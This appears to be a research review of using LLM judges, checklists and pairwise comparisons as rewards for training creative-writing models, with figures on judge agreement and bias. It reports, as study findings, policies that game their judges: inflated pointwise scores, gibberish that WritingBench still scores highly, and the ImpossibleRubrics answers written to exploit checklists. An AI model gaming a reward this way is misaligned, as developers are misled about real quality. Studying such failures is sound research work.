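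To test these standards, five annotators with a background in linguistics compared pairs of responses to 300 requests. The critic agreed with them 83% of the time. With criteria written for each request, ChatGPT-4o agreed 79% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 87%. Agreement fell to 69% for ChatGPT-4o and 65% for Claude with one general list of criteria, and to 40% and 59% with lists that experts had written for each domain. This suggests that criteria have to fit the request, not just the domain.

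An agreement rate of 83% is good for such a subjective task, but it probably overstates how well the critic can measure the effect of training. Each pair of responses came from two randomly chosen models, some of them far apart in ability, whereas a single model may change much less during training. The figure also covers every kind of writing, and agreement on tender proposals is weak evidence of agreement on poems.

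The researchers let models write up to 16,000 tokens but cap the critic's input at 2,048 tokens "for scoring stability". If this is literally true, the critic's score for a long story doesn't reflect how the story ends.

### When both judges have the same taste

Researchers usually test a policy with a different judge from the one that trained it. This guards against quirks of the training judge, but not against preferences that both judges share. Suppose that each judge's score for a story is the sum of three parts:

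training score = q + s + e₁

test score = q + s + e₂

Here q is the quality that readers care about, s is how well the story fits a taste the two judges share, and e₁ and e₂ are each judge's own quirks. Training raises the whole first sum. If q rises by 0.02, s by 0.08 and e₁ by 0.05, the training score rises by 0.15 and the test score by 0.10. The test score leaves out the 0.05 that came from the first judge's quirks, but four fifths of the remaining gain comes from shared taste. Adding a third or fourth model as a judge doesn't help if it has the same taste.

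There are good reasons to expect a large s. Judging models learn from overlapping text and often from each other's output, as WritingBench's critic did. Projects also use similar procedures and instructions, so their models will tend to produce similar criteria for a good story. *Writer-R1* has its judge score and comment on each dimension in turn, which is nearly the same procedure as WritingBench's. In *UniCreative* (2026) a model writes five criteria to suit each request, and in *R2-Write* (2026) a model chooses six to eight. Both papers' instructions name originality as a criterion for creative pieces.

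WritingBench used its critic to pick the better half of 24,000 training examples, trained two small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) on that half, and scored the results with the same critic. Both models then scored 8.49 out of 10, up from 7.43 for one and 6.35 for the other. That put them ahead of ChatGPT-4o (8.16) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (7.71), and almost level with DeepSeek-R1 (8.55). It seems more likely that the small models had learned a style that the critic scores highly than that they had become better writers than the commercial ones.

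Nearly all the gain came from imitating the examples, though, rather than from the critic's filtering. Models trained on all 24,000 examples scored 8.46 and 8.45, so the filter added 0.03 and 0.04 points. On a second benchmark with a different scoring method, the small models also improved, but the filter added 0.01 for one and nothing for the other.

### Human readers

Only people can show whether q has risen, and few of these studies report what people thought of the trained policy's writing. *Writer-R1* is the main exception. Its four experts found around nine tenths as much improvement as the benchmark's critic measured. This is the strongest evidence that checklist training does more than raise the scores that other models give. The evidence would be stronger if the experts had not used the benchmark's criteria, because readers who are told to look for five qualities will notice them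 in the writing of a model trained to show them.

In July 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall and first among openly released models on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes from the public. The voters had no checklist, which makes their votes better evidence. But they voted on whatever they had asked about, from programming to recipes, and compared Kimi K2 with rival models rather than with an earlier version of itself, so the ranking doesn't show whether checklist training improved its creative writing.

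The five WritingBench annotators tested the scoring method, not the effect of training with checklists. For Rubicon, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues say they also collected large-scale human ratings of responses. They give no figures, but say that standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect the raters' opinions.

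## Is it better to score drafts singly or to compare them?

The people whose votes ranked Kimi K2 read two answers and picked the better one. In most of the checklist rewards described so far, the judge instead scores each draft without seeing the others. Researchers call this pointwise scoring, and choosing between two drafts pairwise scoring. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), recommends pointwise scoring when each answer needs a specific score, and pairwise scoring when relative quality matters more. Reinforcement learning seems to need only relative quality, since a draft's advantage depends on how it compares with the rest of its group.

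### The trouble with an 8 out of 10

*UniCreative* points out that a story's score has no fixed meaning, unlike a reward in mathematics, where 1 always means a correct answer. A judge may give an 8 out of 10 to a competent story on an easy prompt and to an excellent story on a hard one.

Scoring every lighthouse story two points too high does little harm in training by itself, because the advantages stay the same. The judge does harm when its standard shifts between drafts of the same story, or when it is so generous that all the drafts score at or near the maximum.

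*QUEST* (2026), a project that trained agents to write research reports, ran into the second problem. Its judge marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and about half of the reports scored close to the maximum. The developers suspected that the judge tended to give high marks because it had nothing to compare a report with.

An absolute score can also keep rising while the writing stays the same. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on fiction, using pointwise scores on a fixed list of criteria. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's stories did not consistently win more comparisons with the untrained model's stories. A reward based on wins within the group can't inflate this way, because every win for one draft is a loss for another, so the average is always one half.

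Comparison also changes how strongly training reinforces or discourages each draft. Suppose a judge compares every pair of the four lighthouse drafts, and its choices follow their satisfied shares (0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5). B beats the other three, while A and C tie with each other and beat D. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rates of A, B, C and D are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which give advantages of 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41. The satisfied shares gave +0.33, +1.00, +0.33 and −1.67. Comparison reinforces B more strongly because win rates count narrow and wide wins equally, so they don't reflect how badly D failed.

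### What comparison costs

Eight drafts take eight pointwise readings, but they form 28 pairs. Sixteen drafts form 120. Judging every pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

A developer comparing two drafts may well want to show them to the judge in both orders, because the order can change which one it prefers. In *RARE* (2026), a study of video scripts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 compared scripts from two versions of a trained model on 596 requests. Over 80% of their preferences stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order, and the comparisons still favoured the same version as the pointwise scores had. Either method can rank two models when there are hundreds of requests to average over, but ranking eight drafts of one story is harder because there is little to average.

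A preference also carries less information than a set of checklist verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that verdicts on two drafts always show which one scored higher, but knowing which draft won doesn't show which criteria it met. The policy loses little, since an ordinary checklist reward also reaches it as a single total. The developer loses more, because a win rate doesn't show that every draft has the same weak ending. Eight terrible stories compared with one another have an average win rate of one half, as do eight excellent ones.

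The choice of opponent matters too. After the inflated scores, *QUEST* had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger model. The policy lost nearly every time, so almost all of its rewards were zero. Drafts need to be compared with others of roughly the same quality, and the policy's other drafts are the easiest source.

### Self-principled critique

A judge also needs criteria for its choice. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a judge to write its own. Given a request and one or more answers, the judge writes principles suited to that case, critiques the answers under those principles, and then gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

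An early experiment showed why the judge needed training to write useful principles. GPT-4o chose the better answer in difficult chat examples 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to the right choice, accuracy rose to 77.8%. The weaker Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter relied on knowing the right answer, so the filtered results show how much good principles can help but not how to find them.

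The training, called self-principled critique tuning, has two stages. In the first, the judge learns to imitate sampled critiques whose scores agree with the known preferences. The researchers discard examples that the sampling model always gets right, because they are too easy. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward much like the one Rubric-ARM later used. When there are two or more answers, the judge receives 1 if it gives the highest score to the answer known to be best, and −1 otherwise.

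No one tells the judge which principles to write. Principles that lead to correct scores simply become more likely.

Liu and colleagues classify this judge as pointwise because it gives every answer its own score. But it can read several answers together, so its scores may already reflect a comparison. To spread out bunched scores, Liu and colleagues have the judge assess the same answers several times, writing new principles each time, and software adds up the scores. Over eight rounds, the total can range from 8 to 80, and two answers that tied in one round will often have different totals. A second model can discard poor critiques before the scores are added up.

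### Writing-Zero

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba adapted this judge to creative writing and had it compare only two responses at a time, because they found that adding more interfered with its judgments. They started with about 200,000 human preferences, 30,000 of them about writing. They used a scalar reward model trained on the full set to rescore the writing pairs, and kept about 10,000 in which the preferred text scored high and well above the other. This removed doubtful labels, but probably also many close comparisons on which readers of fiction disagree.

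The judge's instructions contain four general standards, none of them literary: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. The judge has to add standards for the particular request, compare the two texts on every standard, assign weights that add up to 100%, and give each text a score between 0 and 10.

To show the judge what such an assessment looks like, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that favoured the first text about 60% of the time, assess 1,000 pairs in both orders. They kept a pair only if Claude agreed with the human choice both times. Half of the pairs passed, which gave 1,000 examples for this "cold start".

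Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for agreeing with the human choice. The reward was 1 if the preferred text scored at least two points higher, −1 if it scored lower and 0 for a tie. A smaller lead earned only part of the reward, so scores of 7.5 and 7.0 earned 0.25, which encouraged the judge to give the texts clearly different scores. A further reward kept the scores within the permitted range.

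After the cold start, the judge favoured the second text, whereas Claude had favoured the first. Reinforcement learning on pairs in both orders brought the judge's preference close to even, but the balance still swung from batch to batch. The researchers therefore gave less weight to correct choices of whichever position the judge was favouring, and the swings became smaller. If 60% of the verdicts in a batch favoured the first text, a correct choice of a first text counted 0.8 times as much as usual, and a correct choice of a second text counted 1.2 times as much.

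The finished judge supplies rewards for the writing policy. For each prompt, the software picks one draft from the group at random as the reference, and the judge compares the others with it. A draft that scores higher than the reference gets +1, and any other gets −1. The software uses these numbers directly as the advantages. Because the reference is random, wins and losses should balance on average, so the software doesn't have to subtract a mean.

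Comparing the drafts in a group of 16 with a single reference draft takes about 16 comparisons instead of 120. But a draft's reward then depends on which draft is the reference. If A is the reference in the lighthouse group, B gets +1 and D gets −1. If B is the reference, A, C and D all get −1, although D is much worse than A and C. To limit this problem, the software drops a group of 16 if at least 13 verdicts are the same.

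Jia and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-32B-Base with this method, which produced Writing-Zero, and another with a scalar reward model and the usual advantage formula:

| | Scalar reward | Writing-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on creative-writing pairs | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Policy's score on the company's writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Policy's score on WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |
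| Average length of a response | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of added explanation | 417 | 58 |

The untrained model scored 1.23 on the company's test and 6.89 on WritingBench. The over-explanation that Jia and colleagues set out to prevent fell by 86% compared with the scalar-trained policy, but it did not disappear. Writing-R1, a related model trained with the same judge, wrote a farewell card for a cat of 15 years and then added five numbered points about the card's design.

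The two writing tests disagree about the scalar-trained policy. WritingBench scored it above both Writing-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, even though Jia and colleagues had noticed early on that its responses were degenerating into largely unreadable gibberish. The company's test, which uses a reward model fitted to the company's own human preference data, did detect the gibberish. A small rise on WritingBench, like some of those in the previous section, is therefore weak evidence of better prose.

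Human readers assessed only Writing-R1, which started from a model already trained on examples. On 166 requests, they preferred Writing-R1 47 times, preferred the starting model 13 times and rated the two equal on the rest. Against a version trained with the scalar reward, Writing-R1 won 28 times and lost 18, a margin small enough to be due to chance.

The less accurate judge trained the better policy here, as did the checklists that scored below a reward model on RewardBench. The scalar model may have been more accurate because it had learned from all 200,000 preferences. The researchers had also stopped training the comparing judge early, by which point the software was discarding more than 95% of pairs because the judge always got them right or always got them wrong. But the scalar model seems to have been much easier to fool with the unusual texts that a policy learns to produce.

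### Rubric Curriculum RL

Writing-Zero's judge needed thousands of human preferences, but Motwani and colleagues, at Oxford and Microsoft Research, used none. Their judge is a frozen copy of the policy, taken before training, and it compares drafts one criterion at a time.

Having a model choose among its own drafts relies on the idea that it can recognise a better story more easily than it can write one. In a test of this idea, small models each wrote several drafts and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen drafts to single drafts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

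If a judge chooses between two drafts, the expected gain in quality is

gain = μ × ν

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two drafts. The second factor, ν, measures how far the judge's chance of picking the better draft exceeds one half, with larger differences in quality counting for more. Suppose two drafts differ by 0.10 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 60% of the time. The gain is then 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.01. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of training, a small step improves quality in proportion to this gain, so even a mediocre judge can help. Quality stops improving if the drafts become alike or the judge can no longer tell them apart, and it falls if the judge comes to favour the worse drafts.

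To keep the judge from reaching that point, the researchers change what it looks for. Training begins with a single criterion, whether the story fulfils the prompt. Every 100 steps the software adds another, from plot coherence and character depth to originality, until there are 13. Let W be a draft's win rate on one criterion against the other drafts in its group. After the first stage, the reward is

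R = ½ W_new + ½ × (average W over all earlier criteria)

The interval of 100 steps came from experiments that trained models on a single criterion. Their stories kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Training on one criterion alone for too long seems to make stories worse, even when the criterion is sensible.

The main experiment used the 4-billion-parameter model, 200 prompts and groups of eight drafts. Comparing every pair on all 13 criteria takes 364 judgments per prompt. The researchers found this manageable and suggest tournaments for larger groups.

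Three professionals with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which story. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. This preference was weakest for coherence, at 61.5%. Their agreement was moderate, as is usual for fiction. They compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so the result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show which part of it helped.

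On FictionBench, a set of fiction prompts for comparing two models' stories, GPT-5.2 as judge chose the comparison-trained model's stories 71.4% of the time over those of a model trained on pointwise scores for the same kind of criteria. The pointwise model's win rate against the untrained model levelled off early at 55–65%, while the comparison-trained model's was still rising after 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300. Motwani and colleagues report that other ways of training a model on its own judgments stall or collapse within 50 to 250 steps. Their comparison-trained model also kept 93% of the original randomness in its word choices, compared with 73% for the pointwise model, so its drafts still varied enough for the judge to choose between them.

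The result can depend on whether the test judge scores stories singly or compares them. On another fiction benchmark, Creative Writing v3, Claude 4.5 Opus scored the trained model's stories slightly lower than the untrained model's when it marked them singly (40.0 against 40.8). But when it compared the two models' stories, it preferred the trained model's 59.2% of the time.

### Two judges trained on stories

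*UniCreative*, from Baidu and two Chinese universities, trained its judge on about 43,000 preferences between stories in English and 6,000 between short greetings in Chinese. The judge writes criteria from the request alone and then picks the better of two texts. The training software swapped the order of the texts half the time.

The method compares each draft with another picked at random from its group and gives it +2 for a win or −2 for a loss. It also requires a plan before long texts and forbids one before short texts, on the theory that planning stifles a greeting or a poem. A draft that breaks this rule loses 5 points, and a draft of the wrong length can lose up to 5 more. A draft that wins its comparison but breaks the planning rule therefore scores −3, while one that loses but follows every rule scores −2.

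The trained judge agreed with commercial models about which story was better 80.7% of the time, up from 68.8% before training. The largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 77.1 to 82.4 on WritingBench and from 73.7 to 80.8 on the benchmark's literature and art section. The share of its greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%, on a test drawn from a dataset also used to train the judge. Models gave all these ratings, so it is unknown whether human readers would notice the improvement.

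In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), also at Alibaba, built a judge for stories that continue a given plot. They report that professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs of continuations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasons for these choices, and the researchers kept about 1,400 examples in which it agreed with the screenwriters whichever continuation came first. They used the remaining pairs for reinforcement learning, along with pairs on which several commercial models agreed. An appendix instead attributes the preference labels to models such as Gemini, so it isn't clear how much the judge learned from the screenwriters' choices.

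On 500 separate pairs labelled by screenwriters, the judge chose correctly 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a scalar reward model of the same size. The judge's choices then provided the reward for training a 72-billion-parameter policy that had already been trained on a large body of fiction. As in Writing-Zero, each draft got +1 or −1 depending on whether it was judged better than a random draft from the group.

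Human annotators compared stories written for 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained policy's stories to those of the model it started from 72.4% of the time and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time. Against a policy trained in the standard way with the scalar reward model, it won 66.8% of the comparisons and lost 20.9%.

### Comparison, criteria or the judge's training?

Writing-Zero can't show that comparison itself caused its improvement, because its judge also wrote out its reasons and learned from different data, and the policy's training algorithm changed too. *UniCreative* can't isolate the effect of comparison either, because it includes no version with pointwise scores.

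Li and colleagues come closer to an answer. They trained another policy with their full method but replaced the judge with the scalar reward model, and people preferred stories from the policy trained with the judge 62.7% of the time. This separates the judge's effect from that of the training algorithm. But the judge both compares texts and writes reasons, while the scalar model does neither, so the result doesn't show how much comparison alone helped. The scalar model was also barely better than chance, which made it a weak baseline.

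The experiment that isolates comparison comes from Motwani and colleagues, who trained the same model with and without comparisons, and with and without the gradual introduction of criteria:

| Training | FictionBench: wins against untrained model | Creative Writing v3: wins against untrained model | Creative Writing v3: mark out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, all criteria at once | 57.5% | 61.1% | 48.5 |
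| Pairwise, all criteria at once | 69.6% | 68.2% | 47.6 |
| Pointwise, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 61.4% | 49.8 |
| Pairwise, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 69.3% | 50.1 |

GPT-5.2 judged all these stories. On FictionBench, comparing drafts adds 12 points when all the criteria apply from the start and 18 when they are added gradually. Adding the criteria gradually contributes 4 points with comparisons and nothing without them. Each FictionBench run uses 40 pairs of stories, so 4 points may be noise. Three random orders of the criteria gave win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%, all at least as good as the order the researchers designed.

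Comparison helps less on the marks in the last column, lowering them by 0.9 when all the criteria apply at once and raising them by 0.3 when they arrive gradually. Most of its benefit appears when the test also compares stories. Single marks may be too coarse to register a real improvement, or the policy may have learned what wins a direct comparison. The human readers can't settle this, because they saw only stories from the full method and the untrained model. The gradual schedule also improves the rating that Creative Writing v3 calculates from contests with other models. With comparisons, it raises that rating from 1,195 to 1,577, so it may help more than the FictionBench results suggest.

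It is harder to isolate how much the criteria themselves contribute, because none of these writing experiments included a policy trained with a judge that compared drafts without criteria. Liu and colleagues' results with filtered principles suggest that good criteria help a weak judge considerably and a strong one slightly, but they measured the judge's choices, not the writing of a policy trained on those choices.

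Training the judge makes it more accurate. Li and colleagues' judge had first learned from examples, and reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 68.3%. Special training is not essential, though, since Motwani and colleagues got their results with a small judge that had none.

How much comparison helps also depends on the kind of text. Motwani and colleagues repeated their experiment on medical conversations from HealthBench, where pointwise scores with all the criteria at once improved the model by 8.3%. Introducing the criteria gradually raised the improvement to 13.4%, and adding comparisons as well raised it only to 14.6%. They suggest that a judge can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without seeing another answer, but has more trouble deciding whether a story has a clear plot without another story to compare it with.

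## How far do raters agree, and what does disagreement do to training?

The three professionals who read stories by Motwani and colleagues' trained model agreed only moderately with one another. When experienced readers disagree about which of two stories is better, no judging model can agree with all of them, which limits how accurate a checklist reward can be. This raises the question of how the judge's mistakes affect the policy.

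Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two raters who say yes to almost everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If two editors each pass 80% of stories and agree on 80% of them, the agreement expected by chance is 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Fleiss' kappa applies the same correction to three or more raters.

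### Fourteen tests of a short story

The most detailed measurement for fiction comes from Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?* They started from the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, an established test of human creativity, and asked eight writers and teachers of writing how they would measure the same qualities in a story. They then condensed the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests, which make up the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. These include whether the ending feels "natural and earned" and whether the story has turns that are both surprising and appropriate. A story's score is the number of tests it passes, so this is in effect a fixed checklist with equal weights.

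Ten other experts, among them professors of creative writing and literary agents, applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve had appeared in *The New Yorker*. Three language models of the time had written the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts judged each story without knowing who wrote it, which produced 2,016 verdicts:

| Test | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|
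| Coherence | 0.27 |
| Character development | 0.31 |
| Structure (surprising but fitting turns) | 0.39 |
| Perspective and voice | 0.44 |
| Ending | 0.48 |
| Original theme | 0.66 |
| Subtext | 0.66 |
| **Average of all 14** | 0.41 |

Coherence tied for the lowest agreement, even though it sounds like one of the safer things to ask a judge about. The experts agreed much more on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69 between their counts, than on which ones it passed. That is encouraging for a checklist reward, because the policy receives only the total.

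But these stories differed widely in quality. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests, while the three models' stories passed between 9% and 30%. Eight drafts of the same story from one policy are much more alike, and experts would probably agree less about them.

### Error or taste?

A low kappa can have different causes. One expert may have missed a clue that another noticed, or both may have read carefully and wanted different things from an ending. Asking the same readers again later would help distinguish these causes. If a reader repeats an unusual verdict, it reflects their taste, but if they reverse it, they were probably unsure or careless the first time. The experts in this study gave only one final verdict per test, so their disagreement could have either cause.

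Averaging over many readers removes most of their occasional slips, but it doesn't resolve differences in taste. If half the readers love an unresolved ending and half hate it, its average score is middling, the same as for an ending that everyone finds tolerable. Training on averages therefore doesn't favor the unresolved ending over the tolerable one.

Some of the disagreement is surely taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues admit that their tests may carry the assumptions of "highbrow" Western literary fiction. Their test for diverse perspectives, for example, penalises a story that deliberately keeps to one character's point of view. Taste is a weaker explanation when models are the judges. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) identified concepts that models struggle to convey to one another, such as comic voice, and found that people agree moderately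 or highly on 76% of them. This suggests that readers can recognise qualities that are hard to put into words.

A developer who drops every criterion on which readers disagree may remove the ones on which human writing does best. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored 24 essays by language models and six by students on a 100-point list. The models' essays averaged about 18 points more, with higher marks for formal features and organisation. The students' essays came first or joint first on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, the criteria on which the readers agreed only weakly. Dropping those criteria would have made the scoring more consistent but removed the students' best results. With so few readers and student essays, this is only an illustration, but the same could easily happen with a checklist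 for fiction.

### The same judge twice

Judging models share some of the problems of human raters and have others of their own. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes chance variation between runs, systematic bias such as a preference for the first text, sensitivity to wording and settings, and disagreement between models. A developer who reruns a judge on the same text will detect only the chance variation.

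A judge's checklist verdicts can vary very little when it grades the same answer repeatedly. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade each of 30 answers about software five times, and all five verdicts matched on 99.2% of the 510 checklist items. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a judge assess each of ten attempts at reasoning problems ten times and found an agreement rate of 0.983.

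Those criteria concern code and reasoning, where the answer to a yes-or-no question is often plain. Literary judgments seem to vary more. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 13 models three times which of two passages better matched a given style. The models' average consistency score was 0.78. Part of the gap may come from the task, since choosing between two passages of similar quality is harder to do consistently than deciding whether an answer names a function. Repeating checklist evaluations of whole stories and measuring how often the verdicts change would show how much.

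How judges are asked for their verdicts also affects repeatability. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges assess medical and scientific answers five times under several sets of instructions. Judging all the criteria in one call made the verdicts less repeatable in seven of eight settings. Scores from 0 to 10 were more repeatable than yes-or-no verdicts, also in seven of eight settings, although the measure of repeatability was adapted for scores.

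### Different judges

Two models given the same checklist often reach the same verdict. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) compared an answer written to exploit a generated checklist with a baseline answer, using three Claude models of different sizes as judges. Changing the judge affected whether the exploit scored at least as high as the baseline in only 4 of 60 cases. The choice of checklist mattered more. In the Claude Opus results, the exploit worked against some generated checklists and failed against others in 27 of 45 hard cases.

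Rao and Callison-Burch found that models' mistakes are correlated, which makes agreement between models less reassuring. They measured agreement on graded criteria with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. On learners' essays, four judging models had an average agreement of 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the human labels. On whole dialogues, the figures were 0.61 and 0.35. The models agreed more with one another than with the human labels in all seven collections of text with graded criteria. When one of the four was wrong and most confident, the others gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent.

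Some of this gap may reflect unwritten conventions. The models read Rao and Callison-Burch's wording of the criteria, while the human raters had worked from each benchmark's original instructions. If the models share a tendency to mark low, that would also lower their agreement with people without changing how they rank the texts. Even so, a second model's agreement adds much less confidence than a developer might expect.

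When models disagree about a checklist item, human experts often disagree about it too. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three models with three human experts on 4,052 checklist items about financial reports. The experts disagreed among themselves on 60% of the items that split the models, compared with 17% of the items on which the models were unanimous. Disagreement between models is therefore often a sign that an item is unclear or debatable, and a developer can then rewrite or reconsider it.

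### Wording, order and labels

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of criteria without using human labels made judging models agree more with one another but not with people. The clearer wording can express an interpretation that readers don't share. For example, if "the ending follows from what came before" becomes "the last scene mentions an earlier event", models will apply the new criterion almost identically but reward endings that mention an earlier event without following from it.

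A criterion's position in a checklist can affect a judge's answer, just as a draft's position can affect the choice between two drafts. Developers can correct a preference for the first draft by showing both orders, as Jia and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter judge gave more yes answers when the whole checklist was in one call than when the criteria were in separate calls. The increase was much larger for criteria at the start and in the middle than for those near the end. A 20-billion-parameter judge's answers changed only slightly. Separate calls therefore seem more worthwhile for small judges than Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of larger ones suggested.

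Information about the author can matter more than any of this. Haverals and Martin used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 models which version better fitted the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the two labels swapped:

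| Labels shown | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Labeling GPT-4's passages human-written rather than machine-written raised their share of preferences by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. Haverals and Martin also report that the same feature could count for or against a passage depending on its supposed author. The bias also appeared with neutral labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and when the models ran without randomness.

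This bias should do little harm in ordinary training, because every draft in a group comes from the same policy and none carries a label. It matters more when a developer compares drafts with published stories or tests a trained model against human writers. The bias also shows that a judge can give a coherent explanation for a preference that came from outside the text.

### Judges against experts

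Chakrabarty and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the stories apply the 14 tests. The models' average agreement with the experts' majority verdicts was no better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.01 and 0.04. These were 2023 models, and current ones are far more capable, so the result is mainly a warning that a plausible assessment may not match expert judgment.

Later comparisons are mixed. When 60 people and 60 language models wrote five-sentence stories around given words, model judges and non-expert readers rated the models' stories as more creative, but experts generally did not. The experts' ratings tended to match automatic measures, on which the models' stories scored below the average person's for novelty, surprise and diversity. These models, too, date from 2024 or earlier. If the pattern still holds, checking a model judge against non-expert readers could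 confirm a preference that experts would reject.

In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o could match a ranking of 90 poems, based on where the poems had been published, more closely than non-expert readers could. That ranking reflects editors' choices, which are only a rough measure of quality.

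A judge can also choose the right text for the wrong reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split people's explanations of their choices into separate reasons and counted how many also appeared in a judge's explanation. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, and people preferred the response that named the product and kept to the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose that response. The explanation from o3 included three of the people's four reasons, while the one from o3-mini included none and instead mentioned the emoji and a heading announcing that the advertisements were under 100 characters. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. The best of the 19 models matched only about 40%.

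Wang and colleagues also built a test from creative writing, on which the models ranked in much the same order. They began with 350 examples, each labelled by three people, and kept the 207 on which the labellers agreed. This filter makes the remaining labels trustworthy, but it removes about two fifths of the examples, presumably including many on which taste differs.

A judge's reasons matter for training because a judge that relies on emoji and headings will be wrong when drafts have those features without the quality that usually goes with them. Wang and colleagues therefore rewarded their judge with the product of two scores, one for choosing correctly and one for matching the human reasons, so a correct choice with none of those reasons received no reward. Training a policy with this judge improved the policy's creative writing results on Arena-Hard by 7%.

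### Does splitting the judgment help?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), found that splitting a scoring guide into separate criteria increased the average error of all five language models tested, measured against expert scores. The models graded 235 argumentative essays by school pupils, which experts had scored from 1 to 6. Each model used the whole guide in a single call, and also a version split into two criteria, each with three parts. With GPT-4o, splitting the guide raised the error from 0.119 to 0.155, where 0 is perfect, but with GPT-4.1 the error barely changed (0.134 and 0.136). Three non-experts who graded a sample of the essays had an error of 0.159.

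The experts had given each essay one overall mark, which favours a judge that does the same. Dev and colleagues set the weights of the parts using artificial essays and ran each version only once. Their measure also penalises uniformly harsh or generous marking, which doesn't affect training. The test is still useful evidence against assuming that more structure brings a judge closer to expert opinion.

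### What one wrong verdict does

In the lighthouse group, drafts A, B, C and D earned 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose the judge wrongly decides that A shows the keeper's motive through action. A then scores 1.0, and every draft's advantage changes:

| Draft | Correct advantage | After one wrong verdict on A |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.33 | +1.07 |
| B | +1.00 | +0.53 |
| C | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| D | −1.67 | −1.60 |

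Training now reinforces A twice as strongly as B and stops reinforcing C, although the judge judged both B and C correctly. The policy also gets credit for a motive it never showed.

How often this happens depends on how large the errors are relative to the real differences between drafts. Suppose the judge gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The error in one verdict then has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. With seven equally weighted criteria, the error in the average score has a standard deviation of 0.3 / √7, or about 0.11. The true rewards in the lighthouse group have a standard deviation of 0.15, so the noise is about three-quarters as large as the real variation between drafts.

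*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives the formula for unequal weights:

Var(r) = τ² / M_eff, where M_eff = (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j²

τ is the standard deviation of the error in one verdict, and M_eff is the effective number of criteria. The seven lighthouse weights add up to 10 (ignoring the minus sign) and their squares to 16, so the list is equivalent to 6.25 equally weighted criteria and the noise rises to 0.12. By Gupta and Joshi's formula, the errors also shrink the real differences to 80% of their size, so the true spread of 0.15 becomes 0.12 and half the variance in the rewards is noise. Under these assumptions, B would outscore A only 63% of the time, tie 15% of the time and lose 22% of the time.

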